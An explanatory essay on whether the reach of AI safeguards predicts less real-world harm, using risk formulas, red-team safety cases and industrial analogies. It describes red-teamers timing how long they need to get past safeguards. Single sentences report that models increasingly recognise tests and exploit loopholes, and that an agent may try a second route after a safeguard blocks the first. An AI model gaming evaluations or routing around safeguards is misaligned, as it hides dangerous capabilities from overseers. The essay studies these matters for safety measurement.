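# Whether safeguard coverage can stand in for reductions in real-world harm

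## Safeguard coverage and why it is used as a target

Safeguard coverage is the share of AI systems, uses or risks that a safety measure reaches. AI developers report it, independent raters base grades on it, and lawmakers in the European Union and California have made parts of it legally required. They ultimately want less harm, such as fewer successful cyberattacks or a smaller chance that someone uses a model to help build a biological weapon. They use coverage as a substitute because it is much easier to count than harm, but it is a good substitute only to the extent that harm falls as coverage rises.

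A recent example is self-assessment, a system that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has run since June 2026. After Claude answers a user, the system appends a short instruction for the model to assess the conversation. The model then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a human should look, and whether the model refused. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* gives the system's coverage as "a large portion" of Claude's global traffic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the model Claude Fable 5, the check flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate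 of 1%.

It is hard to work out from either figure how much harm this prevents. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so misuse that both miss does not lower it. Self-assessment only marks conversations for later review, and Anthropic relies on other safeguards to stop harmful requests as they happen. The benefit therefore depends on what reviewers do with a flag, and how soon. Zhang and colleagues report that the system has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This is better evidence than the traffic share, though discovering misuse does not by itself prevent harm.

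### Terms

A *safeguard* is a measure meant to stop an AI system from causing or helping to cause harm. Examples include training a model to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes and adding a filter that blocks such a recipe before it reaches the user. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or will do when someone works around its safeguards, and it prevents harm only if someone acts on the result. Anthropic, for example, has run trials of how much one of its models helps novices with biological tasks.

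*Coverage* (*c*) is the share of relevant systems, uses or risks that an evaluation or safeguard reaches, whatever its quality. A filter that scans 90 of every 100 conversations has 90% coverage, even if it blocks nothing. *Effectiveness* (*e*) is the share of harmful attempts or failures that a safeguard stops where it is in place. A filter that blocks 60 of the 100 harmful requests it scans has an effectiveness of 60%.

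A *proxy* is a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters, and an *outcome measure* measures the harm itself, such as deaths, losses or victims. In online child safety, for example, large platforms run classifiers to detect intimate images of minors, and the presence of such a classifier is a proxy for protection. In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) contrast this proxy with an outcome measure, a survey of nearly 1,300 Canadian teenagers who had suffered sexual victimisation online. Of these, 39% reported such experiences on Snapchat and 20% each on Instagram and Facebook, all of which promise this kind of protection. The survey does not show how effective the classifiers are, because nobody knows how many teenagers would have been victimised without them, and François and colleagues write that no one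 can say how well these algorithms work.

Most measures in the research literature are only indirectly related to outcomes. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles, from 257 academic articles. About 57% of the measures assess the model and 43% its output, while only a quarter assess the interaction between the output and the user (some measures count in more than one category). In a lending system, for example, a researcher can measure how often the system approves applicants from different groups. An unequal rate is a hazard, meaning a condition that could lead to harm, and the harm occurs when a lender wrongly turns a person down. The measured rates are informative about harm only to the extent that they reflect a real inequality and that inequality leads to wrongful rejections. Rismani and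 colleagues found that many measures had little connection to the settings where people experience harm and came with no guidance on what value should cause concern. They studied fairness, privacy and similar principles, with few measures of severe misuse, so their percentages may not apply to tests for weapons or hacking.

### Four kinds of coverage

Claims about coverage differ in what they count: developers, models, risks or use.

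**Coverage of developers** is the share of companies that have a safety policy. This is usually a frontier safety framework, which sets out how a company will test its most capable models for severe risks and respond to the results. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, or 60% of those that promised. The share among all leading developers is lower because some, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, neither made the promise nor published a framework.

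**Coverage of models** is the share of models that a developer tests before release. OpenAI said in 2025 that it improves its models so often that it needs automated tests to keep up, along with slower examinations by experts to check that those tests measure the right things. A faster test makes it easier to raise this kind of coverage, but it may find less. The measure also leaves out models that a developer doesn't plan to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, mentions an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release. It was somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5 and had not gone through the full set of pre-deployment tests.

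**Coverage of risks** is the share of relevant harms that a developer tests for. METR found that three threats were the most common in company policies: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's framework also includes harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), while Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

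**Coverage of use** is the share of traffic that a safeguard filters or monitors. Self-assessment is one example. Another is OpenAI's monitoring, which, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), covers "most internal and external deployment settings", including every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

Anthropic's August report describes a gap in this last kind of coverage. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had that access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. When Anthropic discovered this, it had a model read every message the contractors and staff had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts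 as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the system. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Coverage of this traffic was therefore zero for eleven months, apparently without harm, most likely because hardly any of these people were trying to cause harm. However, the review could have missed cases because it relied on a model to find them. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's own account, a malicious person could probably have got hired at one of the vendors.

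### Coverage as a target and as a grade

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a safety framework. For each systemic risk they identify, they must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers must describe the model's capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Both laws make developer coverage compulsory for some companies, and they also appear to be widening the range of risks covered. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to match the two laws, covers harmful manipulation, which the company's older Preparedness Framework does not track. Anthropic's Frontier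 Compliance Framework also covers cyber offence and manipulation, neither of which is on the shorter list for its main risk thresholds.

The most detailed attempt to grade these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025). They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% if the framework never mentions it, through 25% if it is partially addressed, to 100% if it is fulfilled to the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The median company scored 18%, and scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic). A company that adopted the best provision from the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 54%.

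Since METR reviewed frameworks from the same twelve companies, the two exercises can be set side by side, although their categories match only roughly.

| Topic | Policies that contain it (METR) | Median score (Stelling and colleagues) | Score with best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment / risk treatment | 12 of 12 | 21% | 54% |
| Accountability / risk governance | 12 of 12 | 20% | 75% |
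| Capability thresholds / risk analysis and evaluation | 9 of 12 | 17% | 39% |

Coverage of accountability is either complete or about a fifth complete, depending on how much a framework must contain to earn credit. Even the stricter figure covers only what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether a commitment is present and cannot tell whether it is any good, so a company could earn a high mark for defining danger thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model. They also don't check whether companies keep their commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without the customary report on its testing, even though it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues suggest that moving from the median to the combined best could be a substantial gain in safety if framework quality correlates with risk reduction, but their data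 cannot test whether it does.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a wider scope, with 37 indicators in six domains. A panel of seven experts used them to grade nine companies in July 2026, and overall grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Some indicators directly reward breadth. The institute ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment because of its "broader evaluation suite" and its varied use of outside testers. In that domain, the panel considered tests that companies had carried out and disregarded promises, which was sensible given the institute's view that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

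These graders do not always agree. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, whereas the institute's panel and AI Lab Watch, another rater, both placed Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, where Meta's framework is more specific. That explanation is reasonable, but without data on harm, nobody can tell which ranking predicts it better.

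### Structure, process and outcome

The same difficulty arose in medicine long before it arose in AI. In 1966 the physician Avedis Donabedian published *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, which separates three things an assessor might look at. *Structure* is the setting for care, including equipment, staff qualifications and how a hospital organises its work. *Process* is what doctors and nurses do, such as giving a heart attack patient the right drug. *Outcome* is whether the patient recovers, survives with a disability or dies. Donabedian regarded outcomes as the final test of whether care was effective. But some outcomes take years to appear, and patients also recover or die for reasons unrelated to their care, so an assessor who looks only at outcomes may rate a good hospital poorly because its patients were sicker.

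A published safety framework or an independent audit committee is structure in this sense. Testing a model before release and filtering its traffic are process. The number of people defrauded with a model's help is an outcome. Nearly everything called coverage is therefore structure or process. The institute's index also mostly measures these two, though its 2026 edition added an indicator for major safety incidents, which covers how companies handle harms that their systems cause or allegedly cause.

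### Why people choose coverage

Safeguard coverage is used as a target partly for practical reasons. A regulator can check today whether a company has published a framework, and a company can raise its own coverage by running more tests. The number of cyberattacks next year, however, depends largely on people outside the company, and it is generally fairer to hold an organisation to what it controls. The risk is that coverage becomes a less useful measure once people target it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

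Harm is also hard to count. The worst outcomes that frameworks address, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen, are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence that safeguards work, and coverage figures reflect a change in practice long before the number of catastrophes could. When harm is alleged, its cause is difficult to establish. Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides, but counting these suits does not show what would have happened without the chatbot. Stelling and colleagues add that aviation and similar industries became safer by learning from accidents, whereas some AI harms might be irreversible or global, and capabilities may advance faster than the lessons arrive. If so, waiting for outcome data is a poor plan for the gravest risks, and some proxy is unavoidable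 for them. The argument is much weaker for fraud or sextortion, which happen every day and leave victims whom researchers can survey.

The proxies, however, rest on thin evidence. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's risk management frameworks immature, with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues also found that reliable testing before release had become harder over the preceding year, because models more often recognise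 tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice. Twelve companies published or updated their frameworks in that same year, so coverage grew on paper while a completed test became weaker evidence of safety.

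## How harm depends on coverage and other factors

How much misuse a safeguard prevents depends on its coverage, how often it works, what blocked users do next, and how much the AI would have helped them. Suppose people make *N* attempts a year at some crime, such as breaking into company networks, and ask an AI model for help each time. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*₁ if the person gets that help and with a lower probability *q*₀ if not, and each success causes a loss *L*. With no safeguards, the expected annual harm is *N* · *L* · *q*₁.

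The gap between *q*₁ and *q*₀ is the *uplift*, or how much AI help raises a person's chance of causing harm compared with the help available otherwise. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that uplift should be a core measure of AI safety. They think current practice relies too heavily on benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to get a system to misbehave.

Now add a safeguard. It reaches a share *c* of the attempts and stops a share *e* of those it reaches. Some of the people it stops then obtain equivalent help from another model, tool or method, and their share is the *substitution* rate, *s*. The share of attempts that end up without help is therefore *c* · *e* · (1 − *s*). Those attempts succeed at the lower rate and all the others at the higher one, so the expected harm becomes:

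*N* · *L* · [*q*₁ − *c* · *e* · (1 − *s*) · (*q*₁ − *q*₀)]

This is the *residual harm*, which remains after all safeguards have acted. Compared with the harm when there is no safeguard, it is smaller by the fraction:

*c* · *e* · (1 − *s*) · (1 − *q*₀/*q*₁)

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, attempts to cause harm succeed 10% of the time with AI help and 5% of the time without it. A safeguard covers 950 of 1,000 attempts (95% coverage) and blocks 855 of those (90% effectiveness). If 60% of blocked users find equivalent help elsewhere, 513 of the blocked attempts still get help and 342 do not. About 17 of those 342 succeed anyway, as do about 66 of the other 658. The total is 83 successes, compared with 100 without the safeguard, so the safeguard reduces harm by 17%.

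| Change to the example | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Coverage rises from 95% to 100% | 18% |
| Effectiveness rises from 90% to 100% | 19% |
| Substitution falls from 60% to 30% | 30% |
| Success without AI is a tenth as likely as with it, instead of half | 31% |
| The uncovered 5% of use holds half the attempts | 9% |

Full coverage adds less than one percentage point to the reduction in harm because coverage was already nearly complete. A developer that went from 20% to 95% coverage would raise the reduction from under 4% to 17%. Doubling any one of the four factors doubles the benefit. A coverage target is most useful where coverage is low, and nearly useless once the remaining problem is that blocked users go elsewhere.

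The last row of the table concerns how coverage is measured. The formula uses the share of harmful attempts covered, but developers usually report the share of traffic. The two are equal only if harmful attempts are spread evenly across traffic, and people who want to misuse a model have a reason to look for the part without safeguards. The share of traffic can therefore overstate the share of attempts covered, but it can also understate it. A filter on 30% of traffic would reduce harm by 16% in this example if that traffic contained 90% of the attempts.

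Harm also depends on the number of attempts. If attempts rise by 21%, to 1,210, there are again about 100 successes, and the total no longer shows any benefit from the safeguard. Harm can therefore stay level while a safeguard is working, and it can also fall for unrelated reasons.

### What the model assumes

The formula assumes that the factors are independent, so every attempt is equally likely to meet the safeguard, to get past it and to find a substitute. But a skilled attacker is probably better at avoiding the safeguard, getting past it and finding a substitute, and is also more likely to succeed without AI. The formula also assumes that every success is equally harmful. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 attempts come from skilled people whose successes do ten times the damage, and that the safeguard, where it is in place, stops 97% of the unskilled attempts but only 30% of the skilled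 ones. Its average effectiveness is still 90%. With everything else as before, harm falls by 12% instead of 17%, because the safeguard misses most of the skilled attempts, which do the most damage.

Other simplifications make safeguards look worse than they are. The model treats a substitute as equal to the original, but a blocked user may settle for a weaker AI system or lose weeks searching. The model also leaves out deterrence, though some people may never try because the company bans accounts and reports crimes to the police. Finally, AI help in the model changes only the chance of success. If it also let each person make twice as many attempts, denying it would prevent more harm, and the reduction in the example would rise from 17% to 26%.

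Accidental harm is a simpler case. Suppose a chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose of a medicine, and a safeguard catches some of these errors before the parent sees them. The parent won't go to another chatbot to get a wrong answer, so substitution is zero. If a caught error also does no harm, *q*₀ is close to zero and the reduction in harm is coverage times effectiveness. With the values above, that is about 86%, and full coverage would raise it to 90%. Coverage is therefore a much better proxy for harm reduction in accidents than in misuse. An AI agent that tries a second route after a safeguard blocks the first is an exception, because the second attempt is a form of substitution even though nobody intends the harm.

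### Risk models with real inputs

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a more detailed model of the same form in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They object that company safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do but not for the resulting risk. Their method starts with a scenario, such as a ransomware attack on a small business. It multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that every step of the attack succeeds, and the damage from a success. Experts estimate a range for each quantity, first without AI and then with a model that has a given benchmark score. A computer simulation combines the ranges into a distribution of possible losses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm caused with AI to check the results against.

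*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the estimated risk was higher when attackers used the AI systems of the time. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase, so a model in which AI affects only the chance of success leaves out part of the effect.

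Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar calculation to work out how strong safeguards would have to be. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. To bring this added cost under $1 billion, a benchmark they take from California's Senate Bill 53, safeguards would have to cut harmful exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. If public access is treated as the case with no safeguard, *c* · *e* · (1 − *s*) in the simple model would have to reach 98.5%, compared with 34% in the worked example.

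On that estimate, 95% coverage would be insufficient even with a perfect safeguard and no substitution, because 5% of attempts would still get help. This is a reason to pursue the last few percentage points of coverage. They add little to the percentage reduction in harm, but if the goal is to make a severe harm very rare, even a small gap in coverage can prevent that.

The estimate is rough because it scales with a baseline of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At $100 billion, the required exposure would be about 7%, which 95% coverage could meet. The calculation also ignores the help that AI gives defenders. When Anterola and colleagues assumed that defensive AI cancels all the added harm from phishing and other low-skill attacks, about $18 billion remained. They say their evidence is weakest on how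 much different access restrictions reduce exposure, and a coverage figure would have to be combined with those reductions. They chose the values for these reductions themselves and say that a proper audit would have to measure how often people get past identity checks, monitoring and refusals.

### Diagnostic coverage

Engineers have long used a coverage figure inside a risk calculation. The international standard IEC 61508 applies to electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. A *dangerous failure* leaves such a system unable to act when it has to. The system runs automatic tests on itself to find these failures, and *diagnostic coverage* (DC) is the share of them that the tests detect. Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage*, a glossary entry by the maker of industrial controls, sets out the arithmetic:

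undetected dangerous failures = (1 − DC) × all dangerous failures

The rate of undetected dangerous failures depends on both the total rate of dangerous failures and the diagnostic coverage. A device with ten dangerous failures per million hours and 90% coverage would have one undetected dangerous failure per million hours. A device with one dangerous failure per million hours and 60% coverage would have 0.4, so it would be safer despite its lower coverage.

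Engineers also grade coverage by the share of failures it leaves undetected. *DC*, a glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, lists the bands in the machinery standard EN ISO 13849-1: coverage below 60% counts as none, from 60% as low, from 90% as medium and from 99% as high. Raising coverage from 90% to 99% cuts undetected failures by a factor of ten.

Unlike most AI coverage figures, diagnostic coverage has only dangerous failures in its denominator. A test that runs on every component but finds nothing scores zero, so the measure is closer to coverage times effectiveness than to coverage alone. Of the AI figures given earlier, the 78% for Claude's self-assessment is the most similar.

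A developer's coverage of use rises when it adds a large amount of harmless, filtered traffic. The *safe failure fraction*, a measure used in engineering, rises in a similar way. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, defines it as the share of all failures that are either safe or detected. A device with ten safe failures, nine detected dangerous ones and one undetected dangerous one scores 95%. If it has another 80 safe failures, the score rises to 99%, although the undetected danger is unchanged.

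Even a good diagnostic coverage figure describes only hardware that breaks. Rausand also lists dangerous failures that begin with a mistake in the specification or an omitted safety function, and a self-test cannot detect that a function is missing.

### Layers that fail together

Most hazardous industrial plants have several safeguards, and AI developers also combine refusal training with filters and account bans. *Layer of protection analysis*, which chemical companies developed in the 1990s, estimates the risk that remains with such safeguards in place. An analyst starts with an *initiating event*, such as a pump that keeps running after a tank is full, and multiplies its frequency by each protective layer's probability of failure.

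Suppose the initiating event happens 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. An alarm fails to stop it 10% of the time, and an automatic shut-off fails 1% of the time. If the two fail independently, an accident happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ times a year, or once in 10,000 years. But suppose that whatever disables the shut-off always disables the alarm too, perhaps because both rely on one sensor. Then the alarm adds no protection, and although there are still two layers, an accident happens 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ times a year, or once in 1,000 years.

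Cases in between follow from a formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to the safeguards around language models. If two layers fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the probability that both fail is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

If failures of the alarm and the shut-off have a correlation of 0.1, accidents are about four times as frequent as they would be if the two failed independently. A correlation of 0.3 is enough for the full tenfold increase. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that correlation also matters for AI safeguards. When they tested a set of safeguards together, more attacks got through than they would have predicted from testing each one separately. They also note that a correlated safeguard is still worth adding if it stops anything the first one misses.

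The assumption of independence matters more as the number of layers grows. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with a set of independent techniques whose combined failure probability is one in ten billion. Five independent techniques that each fail 1% of the time would have that combined probability. If all five share a weakness that appears 1% of the time, the probability that they all fail is still 1%.

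Industry has often counted safeguards as protection when they did not work. In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England, and the resulting explosions and fire cost around £1 billion. According to the official investigation, COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the tank had a gauge that let staff follow the filling and an independent switch meant to stop it automatically. Both layers of protection failed, according to the website Human Factors 101. The gauge stuck, as it had on and off for months. The switch needed a padlock to hold it in its working position, but the supplier had not made this clear and nobody had fitted one.

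Britain's Health and Safety Executive later asked its laboratory to examine 15 layer of protection analyses from companies with similar tanks. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, report that many did not show that their layers were independent. Often two layers appeared to share a level sensor or a controller. Analysts usually assumed a 10% failure rate for alarms and the operators who answer them, a figure copied from a standard without evidence from the site. One company divided its risk by five for staff training and by two again for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, though the method allows neither step. Only one of the 15 analyses included a test of how much its conclusion depended on its assumptions.

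Still, 11 of the 15 analyses recommended a new or better system to prevent overfilling, which Chambers and colleagues considered a good position given the problems they had found. A rough calculation can reveal a missing safeguard even when its estimate of the remaining risk is poor.

Two of the method's originators make similar complaints about its use today. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, say that users pick failure rates from a list but don't check or maintain the equipment to that standard. They stress that the method gives only order-of-magnitude estimates, and that analysts cannot use it if the layers are not independent.

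Company studies of pressure relief valves found that the valve itself failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. However, workers had accidentally left a neighbouring valve closed, which cuts off the relief valve, between 1% and 4% of the time, even with a tag marking it as sealed open. The committee that wrote the industry guideline decided that a site should assume a failure rate of 10% until it could prove a lower one. An AI filter can also be turned off, as happened through a setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms, and its measured effectiveness doesn't account for that.

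### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

AI developers have many red-teaming results but no settled way to use them to estimate risk. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has worked with outside collaborators on one way to relate the two. The result is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

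*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that safeguards keep the expected harm below some threshold. Experts write a set of requests that such a novice would need answered. Red-teamers, who are paid based on their success, then try to get the answers out of the protected assistant. The developer records how long each red-teamer takes to get past the safeguards for a given number of requests.

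The result measures the effort needed to get past the safeguards, which is often more informative than the percentage of harmful requests they block. A filter that stops 99% of harmful requests offers little protection if a user needs only an afternoon to find a wording that gets through. Account bans would interrupt the red-teamers' work, so the developer only tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to get a new account to their score. A separate team measures that time.

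An *uplift model* converts the time that safeguards add to an attack into risk. It has two curves showing the chance that an attempt succeeds after a given amount of work, one with an unprotected assistant and one with no assistant. Safeguards delay the attacker, which shifts the first curve to the right. The model then combines the shifted curve with the distribution of how long attackers are willing to keep trying.

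Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. If red-teamers need 40 days to get past the safeguards for 100 requests, the attacker needs 60 days in total. If 30% of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 60, the safeguards stop five-sixths of the attackers who would otherwise have got all 100 answers. The annual risk is the average chance of success across all attackers, multiplied by the number of attempts and the damage from each success. The uplift is this figure minus the risk with no assistant.

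Most of the inputs are judgements:

| Input | Nearest term in the simple model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | *N* | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success | *L* | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with no assistant | *q*₀ | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant | *q*₁ | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
| Time that attackers will invest | None | Expert judgement |
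| Time needed to get past safeguards | *e* | Red-team results, extended by extrapolation |
| Time lost to account bans | *e* | A separate red-team test, with expert adjustment for illegal methods |

This model represents coverage through claims the developer has to defend, not as a number. The developer must show that the test requests represent what real attackers would ask, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in use, and that no other route to harm would push risk over the threshold. If any of these claims is false, the red-team result describes only part of the system. The model also has no separate term for substitution, because it assumes that attackers keep making the same requests to the same assistant. Help from rival models can raise the estimated risk without this developer's assistant, which makes the developer's contribution look smaller while total harm stays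 high.

The developer must also keep testing after release and fix any dangerous weakness within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden discovery of a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets past the safeguards for any question. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a fix within a month was fast enough. They call the one-month limit arbitrary and the whole uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

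They suggest handling the uncertainty by choosing cautious values, for example by hiring red-teamers more skilled than the expected attackers. Too much caution, however, can raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit. Doubt also accumulates over a long argument. If a safety case rests on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%. Murray and colleagues note the same difficulty and warn that simple ways of combining such claims often assume the claims are independent when they are not.

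The approach works best for harms that take weeks of preparation and many requests, because the developer then has time to notice a weakness and fix it. Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about an attack that needs only a few answers and a few days.

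## Risks and systems that coverage leaves out

A safeguard that covers 95% of use can still miss half of the harmful attempts, as in one row of the worked example. Gaps like this are common because the uncovered part is rarely a random sample. People who decline a protection often take more risks in other ways too, and organisations tend to protect their routine operations before their unusual ones.

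### Seat belts

In 1997 the United States government set a goal of raising seat belt use from 68% to 85% by 2000 and 90% by 2005. This was a coverage target, and the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had a method for estimating how many lives a given level of belt use would save.

The method starts with the protection that a belt gives in a crash. According to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2000*, belts cut the risk of death by 45% for people in the front seats of cars. Suppose belts cut the risk by a share *E*, and *F* people die while wearing one. Then *F*/(1 − *E*) belted people would have died without belts, and the belts saved the difference:

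lives saved = *F* · *E*/(1 − *E*)

At 45%, every 55 deaths among belted people imply 45 lives saved. For 2017, NHTSA put the total at 14,955.

The number of lives that higher seat belt use would save depends on use among people in crashes severe enough to kill someone without a belt. Observers can count belt use at the roadside, and NHTSA uses a fitted curve to estimate use in potentially fatal crashes from that figure. The 1994 curve assumed that use in these crashes would reach 100% when roadside use did, but the agency dropped that assumption in 2001.

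Officials estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would prevent 5,536 deaths a year, or about 14% of all traffic deaths. A simple calculation gives a similar percentage for people in vehicles if the new belt wearers are as likely to crash as everyone else. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, checked the estimate against the effects of state seat belt laws passed between 1983 and 1997. They looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws produced, because people buckle up more where driving is dangerous, which can make belts appear to cause deaths in a direct comparison. They estimated that the same increase would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives, roughly a quarter to a half of the official figure. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2023) added 22 years of data and confirmed that the laws save lives.

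One explanation for the shortfall is that the riskiest drivers are the last to buckle up. A law would then persuade the more cautious of the people who don't wear belts and leave the worst drivers unprotected. There is good evidence that unbelted people are more likely to be in potentially fatal crashes. The National Safety Council, an American safety charity, reports that half of the vehicle occupants killed in 2021 were unbelted. For every 50 belted people who died, the 45% figure implies that about 91 belted people were in crashes that would have killed them without a belt. Another 50 people died unbelted, so about 65% of the people in potentially fatal crashes were wearing belts. Roadside surveys at the time put belt use at about 90%. On these figures, an unbelted person was around five times as likely as a belted one to be in such a crash.

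Part of that difference comes from the surveys. Cohen and Einav report that observers typically stood at intersections for 40 to 60 minutes in daylight on midweek days, and the figures cover only the front seats. Belt use late on a Saturday night, or in the back seat, could be quite different.

However, Cohen and Einav found no evidence for this explanation. If the riskiest drivers buckle up last, raising seat belt use from 80% to 90% should save more lives than raising it from 20% to 30%. Their statistical model allowed for such a pattern, but the data did not show one. Their data can't show much about the last few per cent, though, since even in 1998 the highest rate in any state was California's 89%.

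The rival explanation is that belts make drivers feel safer, so they drive less carefully. The economist Sam Peltzman proposed this in 1975. It predicts more deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who face the careless driving but get no protection from the belts. In a simple comparison, Cohen and Einav found more of these deaths where belt use was higher. The pattern disappeared once they compared each state with itself over time and isolated the changes in belt use that laws had caused. Accident counts from 17 states showed no effect either. One version of their model linked the most strictly enforced laws to more deaths outside vehicles, which they could not explain, but another version did not. Overall, the evidence is against any large change in driving.

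Cohen and Einav instead attribute the gap to a mismatch in the official calculation. NHTSA had derived its rate of lives saved from belt use among people in fatal crashes, then applied that rate to belt use observed at the roadside. A gain of 22 percentage points in one measure need not mean the same gain in the other. NHTSA had treated coverage of the general population as coverage of the people in danger, a mistake that can occur whether or not the worst drivers are the last to start wearing belts.

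### Texas City

Some measures mislead because they track the wrong hazard. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review. BP formed and paid for an 11-member panel led by former secretary of state James Baker. The panel published its report in January 2007.

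The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, which usually hurt one or two people, while process safety covers leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many at once. BP had concentrated on personal safety and substantially reduced its injury rate. According to the panel's report, which Izundu covered for the *Oil & Gas Journal*, BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The panel found serious deficiencies in process safety across the company's five US refineries.

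BP's injury rate measured an outcome, people getting hurt, but it was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion because minor accidents and explosions have different causes. Handrails and protective boots prevent injuries but don't keep flammable liquid inside a tower. Explosions are also so rare that a refinery can go years without one while its equipment deteriorates, and in those years the injury rate consists almost entirely of minor accidents.

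The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) called on BP to adopt new safety indicators and improve how it reported incidents. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 754, a standard set of process safety indicators for refineries and chemical plants. The top two of its four tiers count leaks and other releases of material, divided by severity. The third counts the times a plant came close to a release, such as when a relief valve had to open, and the fourth tracks whether staff carry out inspections, training and similar work. The lower tiers are less directly related to deaths, but the events they record are frequent enough for a single plant to learn from.

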